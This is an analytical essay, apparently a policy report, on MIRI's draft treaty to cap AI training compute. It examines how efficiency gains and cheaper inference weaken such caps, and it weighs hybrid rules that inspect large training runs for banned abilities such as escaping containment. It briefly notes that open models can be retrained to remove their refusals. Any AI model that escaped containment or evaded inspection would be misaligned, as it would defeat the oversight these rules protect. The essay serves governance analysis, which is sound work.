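MIRI would have preferred to limit what trained systems can do, but it chose to limit training compute because developers can estimate that before training. It set the limit low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and it considers setting the limit too high far worse than setting it too low.

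A numerical limit also leaves less to argue about. The draft cites the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanied the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It presumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence, so nobody has to prove what the model could do, which is the hardest part of enforcing a ban on an ability.

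The draft also restricts research much more broadly than a ban on self-improvement would. It covers work that would make general-purpose AI significantly more capable or much cheaper to train, whether people or AI systems do it. It also covers research on better AI chips and on ways to train AI across many unmonitored sites. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal.

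MIRI concedes that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argues that the cap would not last without such restrictions. A single invention can undo years of planning. By one estimate, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress.

To check these restrictions, governments would interview researchers and keep track of where they worked. This seems feasible for people, since MIRI's draft puts the technical staff of the top AI companies at about 5,000. It is much less useful if AI does the research, because interviews would reveal little about what a model did in a data centre. The draft lets people keep running existing models because, in August 2025, these did not obviously seem able to advance superintelligence much. Since then, *TasteVal* has found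 that Claude Opus 5.5 chooses experiments more efficiently than human experts. Governments that adopted the draft now would have to restrict the work existing models do as well as the training of new ones, so they would need something like a ban on self-improvement after all.

### How quickly a compute cap decays

A fixed limit on training compute permits better models every year, because developers learn to do more with the same amount. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as its much older GPT-3, but it scores far higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, a limit of C allows effective compute of C × gᵗ after t years. If g is 3, the same limit allows 27 times as much effective compute after three years.

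The true gain could be well above threefold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that it is between twofold and 50-fold. The MIRI analysis of models from 2023 to 2025 gives 16-fold or 60-fold, depending on how it combines the trends at different levels of ability. One commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* thought 60-fold was too high but agreed that threefold was too low.

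| Yearly gain in efficiency | Effective compute under a fixed cap after three years | Years until 10²⁴ FLOP does what 10²⁶ does now |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 8 times | 6.6 |
| 3-fold | 27 times | 4.2 |
| 10-fold | 1,000 times | 2.0 |
| 16-fold | About 4,100 times | 1.7 |
| 60-fold | 216,000 times | 1.1 |

The MIRI figures measure catch-up progress, which is how quickly others can match an ability that somebody has already reached. This is the relevant measure for a cap set just below a known danger, because it indicates how soon developers could legally train a model with that dangerous ability.

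Past gains in algorithmic efficiency may overstate how fast a compute cap would lose its effect, though. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* finds that some improvements save more compute the larger the training run is. In its experiments, switching from an older network design to the transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Much of the measured progress may therefore have come from using a few inventions in ever larger training runs, which a cap would prevent. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* also concludes that the gains would have looked much smaller if compute had not grown.

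This evidence comes from small experiments, the largest at 10¹⁸ FLOP. The experiments also leave out better training data, which Epoch AI thinks accounts for a large part of the gains. One way to get better data is distillation, in which a small model is trained on the outputs of a large one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of its training compute. Under MIRI's draft, the large models of 2026 would still be running and could be used for distillation, unless the approved list excluded that use. If the recent faster improvement in pretraining loss reflects better methods, a cap adopted today would lose effectiveness faster than the historical average.

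To hold the permitted level of ability constant, a government would have to lower its cap as fast as methods improved. With a tenfold improvement each year, the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to 10²² within two years, and the draft requires no approval below that level. Barnett notes that if progress continued unchecked, a single consumer graphics chip might eventually be enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. He concludes that governments wanting to restrain AI for more than a few months would probably need some restrictions on research. Research restrictions are hard to verify, so a cap meant to last has much the same weakness as a ban on self-improvement.

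A ban on a property doesn't weaken in this way, because a model that can break out violates the ban whether training it took 10²⁷ FLOP or 10²³.

### The price of running a model

The cost of running models, which is easily confused with the cost of training them, is also falling. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games fell 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents. Prices fall 75-fold a year when a level of performance is new, slowing to 4.7-fold a year after two years.

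This figure doesn't measure how fast a training cap weakens, because prices also fall when chips get cheaper and when competition forces companies to charge less. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tried to separate these causes. It found that the price of reaching a fixed score fell five- to tenfold a year, with better algorithms accounting for a factor of about three.

Cheaper running also matters because a cap on training does not limit how long a model runs or how many copies work at once, and more running time can make a model more capable. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost for defeating the Zero Energy network was $168. If hacking became cheaper at the rate Roodman and Bye found, the same attack would cost about $13 a year later. That is speculative, since they did not test hacking and part of the fall in cost comes from new models that a strict cap would prohibit. But a government that limited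 only training could not control the rest of the fall.

### Combining a threshold with property rules

Hybrid designs use compute to decide which models to inspect and properties to decide which of those to allow. For example, a developer planning a training run above 10²⁵ FLOP might have to register it before starting. Inspectors would then test saved versions of the model during training for banned abilities, such as escaping containment or doing AI research. If they found one, the developer would have to stop training. A very large model that could only predict the weather would be allowed.

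Inspectors can use the threshold to decide where to look before a model exists, which a property ban alone does not allow. Setting an inspection threshold too low also does less harm than setting a training ban too low, because it wastes some time but does not deprive society of useful models. A government can therefore set the inspection threshold cautiously. The property rules spare harmless large models and stay effective as methods improve.

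MIRI's draft contains a small hybrid of this kind. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the technical body can pause any run that shows "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". The wording is broad enough to cover dangers that nobody listed, provided the inspectors recognise them.

| Case | Compute ban alone | Property bans alone | Inspection threshold with property rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large weather model | Stops it | Allow it | Allows it after inspection |
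| Large new model that can break out | Stops it | Stop it if someone tests it | Stops it if a test during training reveals the ability |
| Small new model that can break out | Allows it | Stop it if inspectors know it exists | Stops it if inspectors know it exists |
| Large new model with an unlisted danger | Stops it | Allow it | Allows it, unless inspectors can pause runs for other reasons |
| Dangerous model that people have already downloaded | Has no effect | Make it illegal but can't recall it | Makes it illegal but can't recall it |

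A government could address unlisted dangers by adding a higher compute limit that no model may exceed, regardless of its test results. *A Narrow Path* proposes a similar limit on general intelligence but doesn't give a number. Both the higher limit and the inspection threshold would become less effective as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency improved tenfold each year, a model that needs 10²⁵ FLOP this year would need only 10²⁴ next year and would escape inspection, so the regulator would have to keep lowering the threshold and inspecting more developers.

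Testing during training doesn't completely solve the problem of late discovery either, because by the time a test reveals a banned ability, a saved version of the model already has it. If the ability developed gradually, frequent tests would at least catch it while it was still weak.

Openly released models are the largest gap. According to MIRI's draft, 50 to 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and many of them were free to download. The draft is not meant to stop people from using these models. Its limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training is intended to prevent large improvements to them, but smaller changes would go unnoticed. The draft leaves groups of up to 16 H100 chips unmonitored, twice the figure in Scher's talk. At the rate assumed earlier, 16 chips could retrain a model for about 18 days before the owner needed approval, which is more than enough time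 to train away its refusals.

Some of these models can run on a consumer graphics card, and inspectors cannot check everyone who owns one. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on such a card trailed the frontier by a year or less. The comparison used general tests and user ratings, so the lag in hacking or AI research could be longer.

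A hybrid could set a stricter standard for publishing a model than for selling access to it, because nobody can recall a model once it is published. Before a developer could publish a model, inspectors might require evidence that it would remain safe even if someone retrained it. This rule would need to bind every country with a capable developer, since a model published in one country is available in the others within hours.
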